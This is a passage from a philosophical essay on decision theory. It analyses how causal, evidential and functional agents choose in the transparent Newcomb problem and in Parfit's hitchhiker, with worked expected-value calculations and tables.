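An evidential agent with the same concern for the real agent will one-box at an even lower chance of simulation. To an agent disposed to two-box, a simulated full box is much like a misreading, since it shows a million that the real box B probably doesn't contain. If the agent gives equal weight to each copy of itself that might be seeing a full box, it one-boxes when it thinks the chance that the predictor runs such a simulation is above about 1 in 99,000.

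### How likely the agent is to be the simulation

The essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* puts the probability that the agent is a simulation at 2/3. In its example, a predictor simulates the agent twice before the real agent chooses, once with a full box and once with an empty one, so two of the three copies are simulations. The probability is still 2/3 after the agent sees a full box, if it had no idea beforehand whether the real box would be full. One simulated copy certainly sees a full box and the real copy sees one half the time, which gives odds of two to one that the agent is a simulation.

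Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to being one copy rather than another, but according to the essay, two leading principles agree on 2/3 here. They give different probabilities if the predictor stops after one simulation whenever the first answer fits the box it showed, because the number of copies then depends on what the agent does.

The 2/3 in Dawn Drescher's essay is for an agent that doesn't know its own inclinations. Drescher worries that an agent strongly inclined to one-box would expect to see a full box in reality, grow more confident of being real, and be tempted to two-box after all. Under the full-box rule, this worry matters little. Suppose the predictor always runs a single simulation with a full box and acts on the result 99% of the time. An agent that would one-box sees a full box once as a simulation and 0.99 times, on average, in reality, so its chance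 of being the simulation is 1/1.99, about 50%. This is still hundreds of times the threshold. An agent that would two-box sees a full box in reality only 0.01 times, on average, so its chance of being the simulation is 1/1.01, about 99%. The surer a causal agent is that it will two-box, the more reason it has to think its choice will decide what goes into the real box.

The assumption that all of an agent's copies choose alike matters more. Drescher is unsure whether causal and evidential agents can make this assumption, which affects their choices when the predictor combines two simulated responses. Under the both-cases rule, the predictor fills the box only if both simulations one-box. If a causal agent in front of a full box expects its other simulated copy to two-box on seeing an empty box, it concludes that nothing it does can get the real box filled, so it two-boxes. It can reason the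 same way in front of an empty box. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are both stable policies for this agent, and causal reasoning alone doesn't move it from two-boxing to the better policy of one-boxing. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 applies to the full-box rule, under which a single simulated response determines whether the box is filled.

Cooper and colleagues find a similar limit in their more general treatment. They build on a theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein for problems in which everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. If the agent weights each copy equally, a causal agent following the policy that is best in advance will never want to deviate from it. But the same may be true of other policies, some of which can be worse.

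The argument still holds if the predictor is fallible. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is 75% accurate in the opaque problem and model it as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4 or 1/3, depending on which theory of self-location it accepts. One-boxing is then better by about $249,000 or $333,000, respectively.

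### Whose money the agent wants

The simulation argument relies on the agent caring about money that someone else will receive. A selfish simulated agent gains nothing by filling a box it will never open, and it can't spend simulated money. It therefore cares only about the case in which it is real, where two-boxing pays $1,000 more. A selfish causal agent takes both boxes for any s below 1.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano makes this point about a version that uses the both-cases rule and puts $10,000 in the larger box, where the agent sees that this box is empty. If the predictor runs detailed simulations, there are three copies of the agent. Two are inside the predictor, one seeing a full box and the other an empty one, and the third is outside. The copy that sees an empty box could help the copy outside by refusing the $1,000, but it has no reason to if it cares only about its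 own future. Christiano argues that it may as well take the money, since there is a 50% chance that it is the copy outside.

He concludes that the agent's preferences change when it looks. Before looking, it cared about every version of itself in proportion to that version's probability. Afterwards, it cares only about the versions that saw what it saw. He compares this to a person who doesn't know at 7 a.m. whether a bell will ring at 8, and doesn't mind whether the version of him who hears the bell or the version who hears silence stubs his toe. Once the bell has rung, he would much rather it were the version who hears silence. On this view, EDT and updateless theories differ more in what the agent wants than in how it should choose.

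By contrast, an agent that wants money for the sake of other people, perhaps to give to a hospital, has good reason to help the real agent get it, even if it is itself a simulation about to end. Christiano accepts that such an agent may be happy to leave with nothing. He adds that someone could go further than he does and apply this reasoning to any prediction about what they would do after seeing something, by supposing that a version of them exists in the hypothetical situation. That person would never fully update on an observation, and EDT, CDT and updateless theories would all give them the same advice.

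His diagnosis is right about the simulation argument, which needs a premise about the agent's values as well as one about the predictor. CDT does not supply the premise about values. Neither does the usual description of the problem, in which the agent cares only about how much money it gets, because it leaves open whether a simulated agent should count the real agent's money as its own.

### Predictors that do not simulate

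A predictor may be accurate without simulating anyone. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose inhabitants differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. A predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores to predict who takes one box with 80% accuracy. Nothing in this process resembles an agent looking at a box and deciding what to do, so an agent that knew how the predictor worked would have no reason to think it was a simulation. Neal holds that such an agent should take both boxes.

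Neal gives the opposite answer for predictors that are almost never wrong. He argues that to be 99.99% accurate, for example, a predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts in detail, since a stray memory or a broken pencil might change the decision. He assumes functionalism about the mind, the view that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, so the simulation would have experiences just like the person's. He therefore thinks that CDT is right in both cases, and that it recommends taking two boxes if the predictor uses categories and possibly one if it simulates. Someone who thinks that a simulation would have no experiences can reject his conclusion about predictors that simulate, because they would know from having experiences that they were not the simulation.

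Neal discusses the opaque problem, but the distinction also applies to the transparent one. A 99% accurate predictor falls between his two cases, and the problem as usually stated doesn't say how the predictor works. Since the threshold is only 1 in 1,000, a causal agent that cares about the real agent's money needs to be very sure that the predictor isn't simulating it before it can safely take both boxes.

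Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. If only behavior determines what counts as the agent, a prediction that always matches the agent's act might count. This would let the simulation argument cover Neal's town, but only by weakening the sense in which the agent might "be" the prediction, since a list of library loans has no point of view for the agent to be uncertain about. It would also bring the argument close to logical dependence. Cooper and colleagues note that the agent in the simulation argument controls either the prediction or the real act, without knowing which, while on the logical account it controls both at once.

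### Simulations with another purpose

Even an agent confident that it is a simulation needs to know what the simulation is for. A reader of Christiano's argument proposed a predictor that simulates the transparent problem but rewards agents for taking the extra thousand. If the simulated agent one-boxed, its real counterpart would not get the prize.

Suppose that the opposite game has the same $1,000,000 prize. Let s be the probability that the agent is a simulation with the usual purpose, t the probability that it is a simulation with the opposite purpose, and r the probability that it is real. Ignoring differences of a thousand dollars in the simulated cases, one-boxing is better for a causal agent if

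(s − t) × $1,000,000 > r × $1,000.

The agent should one-box when s exceeds t by more than a thousandth of r. If it has a 10% chance of being a simulation with the usual purpose and a 5% chance of being one with the opposite purpose, it should still one-box. If the two are equally likely, their effects cancel out, and the agent should take both boxes as long as it has any chance of being real.

The problem description gives some reason to think s is larger, because it mentions a predictor that rewards one-boxing and none that does the reverse. But a simulated agent would have learned that description inside the simulation. Neal notes in passing that anyone who knew a predictor could simulate their thoughts would have to worry that there was no real participant and no money. That possibility favours neither act, since nothing the agent did would then earn anyone money. A causal agent one-boxes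 only if it thinks the predictor in the story probably exists and is simulating it for the reason given there.

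## How a functional agent chooses if it updates on what it sees

Unlike a causal agent, a functional agent intervenes on the output of its decision function instead of on its act, and it doesn't condition its beliefs on what it sees. To find out which difference makes it leave the thousand, we can keep the first and let the agent update on seeing the full box before it chooses.

Arbital's entry on the transparent problem and MacDermott and colleagues disagree about whether a functional agent that updates one-boxes when it sees that box B is full. According to Arbital, an agent that follows timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, one-boxes even if it updates. It has seen the million, but it still concludes from its causal model that box B would have been empty if its algorithm had returned "take both boxes". (Arbital adds that such an agent doesn't get the best result in every problem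 of this kind. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks an agent that has lost a coin toss to pay.) MacDermott and colleagues classify updating FDT as two-boxing and conclude that FDT one-boxes because it is updateless, not because of its notion of causation.

Both answers are correct because they describe different procedures. An agent whose decision function influenced what it now sees can update in two ways, which lead to different choices.

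### One model, three procedures

Let f be the agent's decision function. Then f(full) is the act it returns on seeing box B full, and f(empty) is the act it returns on seeing box B empty. The predictor follows the full-box rule, so it tries to work out f(full), and it errs 1% of the time whatever f(full) is. The agent knows that f(empty) is "two-box". It now sees the million and has to settle f(full). It can evaluate a possible output a in three ways:

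- **Fixed-box updating:** E[V | do(f(full) = a), full]. The agent supposes that the output is a, then keeps only the possibilities in which box B is full.
- **Recomputed-box updating:** E[V_a | full], where V_a is what the agent would get if f(full) were a. The agent first learns what it can from the full box. It then supposes that the output is a and works out everything that depends on it again, including what is in the box.
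- **No updating (FDT):** E[V | do(f(full) = a)]. The agent uses the sight of the million only to tell which output it is considering.

(The names for the two kinds of updating are not standard.)

Both kinds of updating condition on what the agent sees and suppose an intervention, but in a different order. A fixed-box agent supposes the intervention first, because in Pearl's notation a condition written beside do( ) has to hold after the intervention. A recomputed-box agent does the reverse. The order makes no difference to an ordinary causal agent, because taking a box now can't change what was already in it. It matters to an agent that intervenes on f(full), because the prediction depends on f(full) and the contents of the box depend on the prediction.

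### Keeping the box full

A fixed-box agent first supposes that f(full) is "two-box". The predictor would then fill the box only 1% of the time, but the agent discards every possibility in which the box is empty. In the remaining possibility, the predictor made a rare mistake and the agent gets $1,001,000. If f(full) is "one-box", the agent is left with the case where the predictor was right, and it gets $1,000,000. So the agent takes both boxes.

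This agent accepts that the prediction depends logically on its output, so when it supposes a different output, it also supposes that the predictor probably made a different prediction. But this dependence can't affect the payoff it calculates, because the agent then discards every possibility in which the boxes' contents differ from what it sees.

In their classification, MacDermott and colleagues build updating FDT by reversing the arrow in FDT's causal graph that runs from the agent's decision rule to its decision. The arrow then runs from the decision to the rule, because choosing an act logically settles what the rule was. The rule influences the prediction, so updating FDT one-boxes when the box is opaque. When the box is transparent, the agent conditions on the prediction it can see, which blocks the path from its decision to the money in box B.

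(In the transparent problem, the reversed arrow also closes a loop from the decision to the rule, on to the prediction and back to the decision. The loop does no harm here, because intervening on the decision removes the arrow that leads into it from the prediction.)

MacDermott and colleagues argue that choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough for the agent to do better. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that still conditions on its observation gains anything by choosing a rule. To act as it would have committed itself to act, the agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning. This is right for conditioning as they define it, because an agent that compares rules but considers only the possibilities in which the box is full is still comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000.

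### Letting the box vary

People often imagine that something they can see were different. A woman who has just switched on a lamp can see that the room is bright and still say that it would be dark if she had left the switch alone. She infers from the light that the bulb works, then imagines the switch off and works out the result. Pearl analyses counterfactuals in the same three steps: infer the background conditions from the evidence, change one variable, and work out what follows.

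An agent that treats f(full) like the switch can be certain that box B is full and still believe that the box would have been empty if f(full) had been "two-box". This matches Arbital's description. But the agent must first infer something about the predictor, just as the woman infers something about the bulb. The following calculation is original to this report.

Let c be the agent's credence, before it looks, that f(full) is "one-box". The box can be full for two reasons:

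- The agent one-boxes on full and the predictor was accurate, which has probability 0.99c.
- The agent two-boxes on full and the predictor erred, which has probability 0.01(1 − c).

When the agent sees the money, it therefore gives odds of 99c to (1 − c) that the predictor was accurate. The corresponding probability is r = 99c/(1 + 98c).

The agent then supposes each output in turn, without changing its view of whether the predictor was accurate:

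- **One-box.** An accurate predictor fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. A predictor that errs leaves it empty, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000. The expected payoff is $1,000 + $999,000r.
- **Two-box.** An accurate predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A predictor that errs fills it, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The expected payoff is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r.

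One-boxing is better if r is greater than 1,000/1,999, which is just over 50%. This means that 99c/(1 − c) must exceed 1,000/999, so c must exceed about 1%. (The exact figure is 1.001%.)

To see where the 1% comes from, imagine 10,000 agents, of whom 100 would one-box on seeing a full box and 9,900 would two-box. The predictor is right about 99 of the 100 one-boxers, so 99 of them see the million. It is wrong about 99 of the 9,900 two-boxers, so those 99 see the million too. Half of the full boxes therefore come from accurate predictions and half from mistakes, which leaves the agent almost indifferent.

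| Credence in one-boxing before looking (c) | Probability that the predictor was accurate (r) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% | $91,074 | $910,836 | Two-box |
| 1% | 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 | Two-box |
| 10% | 91.7% | $916,750 | $84,333 | One-box |
| 50% | 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 | One-box |
| 99% | 99.99% | $999,898 | $1,102 | One-box |

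The threshold is close to the predictor's error rate, at about 10% for a predictor that is 90% accurate and about 0.1% for one that is 99.9% accurate. The amount in box A matters much less. Even with $500,000 in it, the threshold would be only about 2%.

An agent that is unsure what it will do is well above 1%, so Arbital's conclusion holds for it. It can update on seeing the full box, be certain of the million, and still leave the thousand. Unlike an evidential agent, it doesn't have to be certain beforehand that it will leave the thousand.

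### Two expectations that confirm themselves

In this model, the prediction behind a full box is accurate exactly when the agent is a one-boxer. So r is also the probability that the agent will one-box, given that it has seen the million. The agent one-boxes if r exceeds about 50%, which means it one-boxes if it thinks it is more likely than not to do so.

This makes either expectation self-confirming. An agent that expects to one-box calculates that one-boxing is better and does it, while an agent that is nearly certain it will two-box calculates that two-boxing is better and does that. If the agent starts slightly above or below the threshold and then takes its own reasoning into account, its credence moves further from the threshold until it is practically sure of its choice.

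With the 99% accurate predictor, agents that expect to one-box earn $990,010 on average, and agents that expect to two-box earn $11,000. But a two-boxer wouldn't learn from its experience with a full box that anything was wrong. On the rare occasions when it sees the million, it concludes that the predictor made a mistake, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, as it calculated.

The 1% threshold also makes one-boxing look more secure than it is, because it applies to the agent's credence before it looks. After it looks, the threshold is about 50%. Suppose the agent starts with c at 50%, sees the million and becomes 99% confident that it will one-box. If it then notices how strongly the extra thousand tempts it, and its confidence drops below half, the calculation favors two-boxing.

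Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT because an evidential agent's choices depend on its prior beliefs about itself. The same objection applies to recomputed-box updating, though it is weaker there because the agent needs a 1% credence rather than certainty. The calculation still doesn't determine which of the two expectations an agent should start with.

### How the predictor makes its mistakes

The figures above rest on an assumption about the predictor's errors. Yudkowsky and Soares treat accuracy as a variable separate from the agent's disposition, and a predictor that errs predicts the opposite of what the agent would do. A predictor that has mistaken a two-boxer for a one-boxer would therefore also have mistaken a one-boxer for a two-boxer. So an agent that thinks the predictor erred must suppose that the box in front of it would have been empty if it were a one-boxer.

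A predictor could have the same accuracy without being contrary in this way. Suppose it reads the agent correctly 98% of the time, and the other 2% of the time it can't read the agent and tosses a fair coin. It is right 99% of the time about every agent, because half of its coin tosses give the correct prediction. The calculation for this predictor, also original to this report, is different.

The box is full, so the predictor either read the agent as a one-boxer or filled the box because of a coin toss. If f(full) is "one-box", the box is full in both cases and the agent gets $1,000,000. If f(full) is "two-box", the agent gets $1,000 if the predictor read it and $1,001,000 if the predictor tossed the coin. One-boxing is better if the probability that the predictor read the agent is above 1 in 1,000, which only requires c to exceed about 1 in 98,000.

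The threshold for c is therefore about a thousand times lower than with the contrary predictor. But nobody could tell the two predictors apart by watching agents play, or even by randomly assigning decision rules to agents and recording what they earn, because both predictors fill the box for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. They differ only in what each would have done with a different agent on the same occasion.

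MacDermott and colleagues describe Pearl's three kinds of causal model, which represent associations, interventions and counterfactuals. FDT needs only a model of interventions, though these are on logical variables. Recomputed-box updating needs a model of counterfactuals, which the usual statement of the transparent problem doesn't provide, because it gives the predictor's accuracy but doesn't explain its errors. Still, under either kind of error, the agent needs only a small initial credence that it will one-box in order to do so, although it will two-box if it starts out certain that it will.

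### What timeless decision theory leaves open

Arbital attributes its verdict to timeless decision theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes an agent that represents its decision as the output of an abstract computation, which an accurate predictor also carries out. The agent evaluates the expected utility of the world conditional on each possible output and returns the output with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which roughly requires that an act still look best to an agent that has decided on it.

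This description doesn't specify whether the agent supposes an output before or after it updates on what it sees. If "conditional on each output" includes conditioning on the full box, the agent is a fixed-box agent and takes both boxes. But Yudkowsky also describes the agent as imagining counterfactual worlds in which its computation returns something else. An agent that sees a full box, imagines such a world, and lets the prediction change with the output is a recomputed-box agent. Arbital follows this second description, which seems closer to the theory's purpose, but the 2010 account is compatible with both.

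Yudkowsky accepts that agents have to imagine logically impossible worlds to choose, but says they should avoid the ones they can already recognise as impossible. A timeless agent meets this condition if it admits even the tiniest possibility that further thought will change its answer. In the transparent problem, a tiny possibility lets a recomputed-box agent consider both outputs, but doesn't always make it one-box. With the contrary predictor, it needs a credence of 1% to one-box.

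He also argues that a timeless agent can test its hypotheticals. An agent that wonders what would happen if it took both boxes can try it once, and it will get what it expected. This works when the box is opaque, because an accurate predictor will foresee the experiment and leave the box empty. It doesn't work for an agent that already sees the million. A recomputed-box agent that is nearly sure it will one-box values two-boxing at little more than $1,000, but if it two-boxes now, it gets $1,001,000. The test gives the expected result only if the agent was already disposed to try it when the predictor examined the agent. The argument therefore favors judging f(full) from the agent's position before it looked, as FDT does.

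*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) provides better tools for stating the difference. It uses structural equation models to develop personal decision theory, in which an agent maximises a subjective model of its own counterfactual utility. Each variable in a structural equation model is a function of its causes and some background noise, and recomputed-box updating requires this form to represent the predictor's errors.

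When an agent sees a full box, which choice maximises counterfactual utility depends on the agent's model. The model might imply that the money stays where it is whatever the agent does, in which case two-boxing has the higher counterfactual utility. Or it might link the choice to the decision function and the function to the prediction, in which case the agent would treat the box's contents as depending on its choice.

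The same work proposes to measure a decision theory by what would happen if a hypothetical intervention, such as education or public policy, made a whole population follow it. Under this measure, agents that follow FDT in the transparent problem earn $990,010 each on average, and fixed-box agents earn $11,000. Recomputed-box agents could earn either amount, because their earnings depend on what they believe they will do as well as on the procedure they are taught.

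### FDT's calculation without updating

Yudkowsky and Soares call their functional agent Fiona. In her causal graph, her act depends on the outputs f(full) and f(empty) and on the prediction. The prediction determines what she sees, and therefore which of the two outputs determines her act. When she sees a full box, she intervenes on f(full).

She supposes each output of f(full) in turn and lets the prediction vary with it. If the box then turns out to be empty, she follows f(empty), which returns "two-box". She is therefore comparing the conformist with the agent that always two-boxes. Under the full-box rule, their expected payoffs are $990,010 and $11,000, so she one-boxes.

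The calculation uses a probability of 0.99 for an accurate prediction throughout, although Fiona has already seen the million. She doesn't ask how likely the predictor is to have been right given that the box is full, so her credence that she will one-box doesn't affect the calculation, and she one-boxes whatever that credence is. A recomputed-box agent gets the same two payoffs only when c is 50%, because a full box then leaves its estimate of the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

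The published version misprints $10,010 as "$110,00" and has a misleading slip in the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares display just before the calculation. The formula includes the condition OBS = full next to the intervention. Taken literally, it is the formula for fixed-box updating, which would give $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so Fiona would take both boxes.

The extra condition must be a mistake. Their general equation for FDT doesn't contain it, and their calculation includes cases in which the box is empty, which the condition would rule out. The two procedures are nearly identical on paper, but adding the condition to the same intervention on the same function changes the agent's choice from one-boxing to two-boxing.

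### Why updateless CDT one-boxes too

Updateless CDT, which some philosophers call policy-CDT, one-boxes whether the box is transparent or opaque, because the agent's rule is a physical cause of the prediction. An updateless agent therefore doesn't need logical dependence to one-box here. In MacDermott and colleagues' analysis, the physical and logical graphs for this problem are the same, and updateless CDT makes the same choice as FDT.

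They suggest an experiment that would give such an agent the information it needs, in which experimenters assign decision rules to agents at random and record what happens. Suppose 1,000 agents get the rule "one-box on full, two-box on empty", another 1,000 get the rule "two-box whatever you see", and the predictor then examines them all. The first group would earn about $990,010 each and the second about $11,000. By the usual standards of a randomised trial, the rule causes the difference.

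A trial that assigned acts would give a different result. If the experimenters waited until each agent saw the million and then tossed a coin to decide what it took, the agents assigned both boxes would earn $1,000 more. CDT relies on this second kind of trial, in which the predictor can't foresee the assignments. Both trials are sound, but they measure different effects.

Updateless CDT needs the rule to causally precede the prediction, but a predictor could be accurate without meeting this condition. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a related case, a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Someone could change one copy's policy without changing the other's, so an updateless causal agent doesn't treat its twin's policy as an effect of its own, and it defects. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the code produced a different policy everywhere it runs, so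 it cooperates.

A predictor in the transparent problem could resemble the twin. Suppose it runs its own copy of the agent's source code, with a full box as the input, and never examines the agent's policy. If the agent imagines changing only its own policy, the prediction stays the same. The box is then full with the same probability p whether the policy is to one-box or two-box on seeing it full, so two-boxing is worth $1,000p more in expectation. Updateless CDT would therefore recommend two-boxing, while FDT would still recommend one-boxing. So updatelessness is enough to recommend one-boxing if the predictor examines the agent's policy, but if it uses a separate copy of whatever produced that policy, the agent must also account for the logical dependence between its policy and the copy's output.

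MacDermott and colleagues are therefore partly right to attribute FDT's one-boxing to updatelessness. They point out that updateless CDT one-boxes without logical dependence, and that an FDT agent that updates two-boxes even with it. The first point shows that one-boxing doesn't require logical dependence when the predictor examines the agent's policy. The second holds if the agent treats the box's contents as fixed when it updates, but not if it lets them vary, so it doesn't show that one-boxing requires updatelessness.

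Recomputed-box updating doesn't always need a logical notion of dependence either. A causal agent could update on the full box, imagine that its rule had been different before the predictor examined it, and follow the physical effects from there. It would reach the same 1% threshold, because it intervenes on something the prediction depends on and lets the contents of the box change as a result.

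### What each agent has to know

A fixed-box agent needs to know only what it sees. Once it knows that the box is full, neither the predictor's accuracy nor its own past expectations affect its choice. The two agents that one-box need more information, and a reasonable objection to both is that it is unclear where they would get it.

An agent in front of a full box can't always work out from its present beliefs what it believed before it looked. Abram Demski raises this problem for updateless agents in his essay *Coherent care*. CDT and EDT recommend an act based on present beliefs (plus causal information, for CDT), but updateless decision theory also needs a prior. Demski defends the updateless approach but still considers this a real drawback, because it isn't clear what counts as an agent's prior in real life, or which mathematical truths that prior should already include.

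In the transparent problem, an FDT agent only has to remember that the predictor was 99% accurate, which is part of the problem description. A recomputed-box agent must also remember the probability it had assigned to one-boxing and know how the predictor's mistakes arise.

Demski also asks whether the problem is fair to an updating agent. He thinks of a decision problem as a process that consults the agent's decision procedure, perhaps several times, and then produces an outcome. To find out what the agent would do with a full box, the predictor consults the procedure as if the agent had seen the million. If the predictor then leaves the real box empty, the procedure has answered from a false belief. A fixed-box agent relies on that belief, because it treats the million as certain even when the predictor is only imagining the full box.

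According to *Coherent care*, one remedy is to restrict the predictor to agents who know that they might be imaginary. The agent then believes only that it sees what appears to be a full box, and it must have accurate probabilities about whether the box is really full. This removes the certainty from which fixed-box updating starts and gives an updating agent the information it needs to choose well, much as in the argument that the agent might be the predictor's simulation.

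Strangely, under this remedy, if a predictor imagined the agent in front of a full box and then ignored the result, an updating agent would have to change its probabilities to account for the imagined case. An updateless agent's calculation would stay the same, because the imagined case has no effect on what anyone receives. Demski prefers the more permissive standard, which lets a predictor ask about an observation that never occurs, because it seems to allow a wider range of problems. He leaves open whether the two standards are equally general.

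### Whether private knowledge breaks the dependence

Vladimir Nesov, an early advocate of choosing without updating, argues for a different reason that an agent can't update on unshared knowledge and still handle logical dependence. He imagines sending a perfect simulation of someone's mind away on a spaceship. As long as the person and the simulation receive the same information, they reach the same conclusions, so the person's choice also settles what happens on the ship. If the person learns something that the simulation doesn't, the two may diverge, and the person's choice may no longer settle what happens there.

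The transparent problem doesn't fit this description, even though the agent has seen the million and the predictor had to make its prediction before the box was filled. Under the full-box rule, the predictor works out what f returns when its input is "full", and the agent in front of the million runs f on that same input. The agent and the predictor's model of it therefore share the observation in the sense that matters for f(full), so seeing the money doesn't make the agent's output differ from the model's.

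They don't share the knowledge that box B is really full. A fixed-box agent holds this fact fixed in every hypothetical, so it can no longer represent what else depends on f(full), and Nesov is right about such an agent. But a recomputed-box agent uses the same knowledge to revise its beliefs about the predictor, then lets the contents of the box change when it imagines a different output. An agent can therefore update on unshared knowledge without losing the dependence, provided that it keeps track of which facts depend on its output.

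Nesov allows for this with the qualification that an agent can update if it can separate its knowledge into parts, work out what depends on what, and identify which parts it can use to settle the output it shares with the other computation.

Details that the predictor never considered are a better test of his claim. Suppose the agent can read the serial number on the top banknote in box B, and the predictor knows nothing about serial numbers. If the agent ignores the number, f(full) is the same whatever the number is, and the prediction is as reliable as before. If the agent one-boxes only when the number is even, the predictor can do no better than guess. If the predictor then fills the box half the time, the agent earns about $500,750 on average, compared with $990,010 if it ignores the number and always one-boxes when the box is full. So the agent loses the dependence only if it bases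 its choice on something only it knows.

*Notes on can you control the past* similarly distinguishes a whole person from the procedure they use to decide. Someone who has felt the wind on their face has a history that no predictor's model contains, so the whole person doesn't exist in the past. But if they reduce their situation to a simple, abstract decision problem, the procedure they apply to it may well exist there. In the essay's example, a predictor can't tell what a person will draw but can easily tell whether they will one-box.

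The abstract version of the transparent problem needs to include little more than the full box, the payoffs and the predictor's rule. An agent can know much more than this, including that the money in front of it is real, and still give the answer that the predictor worked out.

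## Parfit's hitchhiker when the time comes to pay

A traveller who got out of the desert because a driver trusted him to pay is in much the same position as an agent who can see the million. He already has the benefit, and paying now can only cost him money.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tells a mild version of the story, in which nobody dies and the sum is not named. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there and, since he can't pay her on the spot, promises her a large reward if she takes him home. But a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies, and he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

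Yudkowsky raised the stakes in his version, which LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes. The traveller is about to die of thirst, the fare is $100, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000 and count dying as a loss of $1,000,000. Their driver cannot enforce payment after the ride, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

### The question in the desert and the choice in town

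In the desert, the driver wants to know whether the traveller can sincerely say that he will pay. The traveller can't pay until he reaches town, so in the desert he can only predict whether he will choose to.

In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver asks whether the traveller can honestly say that he will pay. The traveller knows what he will do in town and can't keep it from showing on his face. The driver may also ask whether the traveller has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will think another in town.

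Parfit argues that the traveller cannot get around this by deciding, in the desert, to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can make this decision, he must believe that he sometimes acts against his own interest, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. The answer he can give in the desert therefore depends on what he would do in town.

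In town, an updating agent conditions on having arrived:

- EDT: E[V | pay, in town] = −$1,000 and E[V | refuse, in town] = $0
- CDT: E[V | do(pay), in town] = −$1,000 and E[V | do(refuse), in town] = $0

Evidential and causal agents both refuse to pay once they are in town. The evidential agent can already see that it is there, so paying would give it no further good news about its rescue. The causal agent knows that nothing it does now can put it back in the desert. Both agents can foresee that they will refuse, so neither can honestly tell the driver that it will pay, and 99 times out of 100 she drives off without them.

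### What paying and refusing are worth

The traveller has two possible policies, to pay if he reaches town or to refuse. Suppose that under either policy he tells the driver he will pay.

- **Pay:** the driver believes him with probability 0.99, and he loses $1,000. Otherwise she leaves him to die. The expected payoff is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- **Refuse:** the driver sees through him with probability 0.99, and he dies. Otherwise he gets a free ride. The expected payoff is 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

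If the driver's accuracy is p, a functional agent in town values paying at −$1,000p − $1,000,000(1 − p) and refusing at −$1,000,000p. It therefore pays if p is greater than 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. Arbital remarks that the problem would be important even if the driver were only fairly good at reading faces.

Using a single accuracy figure assumes the driver recognises honest travellers and liars equally well. Real drivers are probably more likely to doubt an honest traveller than to believe a liar. Suppose she believes 40% of the travellers who would pay and 20% of those who wouldn't. Paying then has an expected value of −$600,400, and refusing −$800,000. She leaves most honest travellers to die, but honesty still doubles a traveller's chance of a ride. In general, paying is better if she believes honest travellers more than about 1.001 times as often as liars.

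With a 99% accurate driver, paying also remains the better policy until the fare reaches about $989,900. This is slightly below the $1,000,000 value of the traveller's life because a traveller who would refuse to pay still has a 1% chance of a free ride.

### How closely the two problems match

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in the transparent problem. Arbital says more cautiously that the problems are structurally similar if the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. As far as the payoffs go, the stronger claim is right:

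| | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the benefit, gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gets the benefit, keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Doesn't get the benefit | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected payoff if disposed to give up $1,000 | −$10,990 | $990,010 |
| Expected payoff if disposed to keep $1,000 | −$990,000 | $11,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which policy is best or by how much, so any calculation that depends only on the payoffs and the 99% leads to the same choice in both problems.

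The right-hand column assumes that the agent takes both boxes if it finds box B empty. The hitchhiker has no corresponding choice, because a traveller left behind has nothing more to decide. He therefore has two policies, while the agent with the boxes has four. The driver can't base her decision on how he would respond to being left, so the empty-box and both-cases rules have no counterpart, and no traveller can play the rebel. This doesn't change what any of the theories recommends in town, or in front of a full box under the full-box rule. But an argument for one-boxing that relies on the hitchhiker supports it only under the full-box rule.

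### When the driver reads a belief

The predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem works out what the agent would do, but the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker reads what the traveller believes he will do, and the traveller may be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this mistake by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know how they would act on reaching the city.

Suppose the driver reads beliefs with 99% accuracy, but the traveller is right about his own later act only 90% of the time, whether he would pay or refuse. The driver's chance of being right about the act is then 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. Paying has an expected value of −$108,892 and refusing −$892,000, so moderate self-ignorance makes a traveller who would pay more likely to be left in the desert, but paying is still much better than refusing.

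Suppose a traveller is sure he will pay, and would be just as sure if he were going to refuse. The driver picks him up 99% of the time whether he would pay or refuse. Paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000. Even a functional agent refuses if it knows this about itself, because its rescue didn't depend on what its decision function returns in town.

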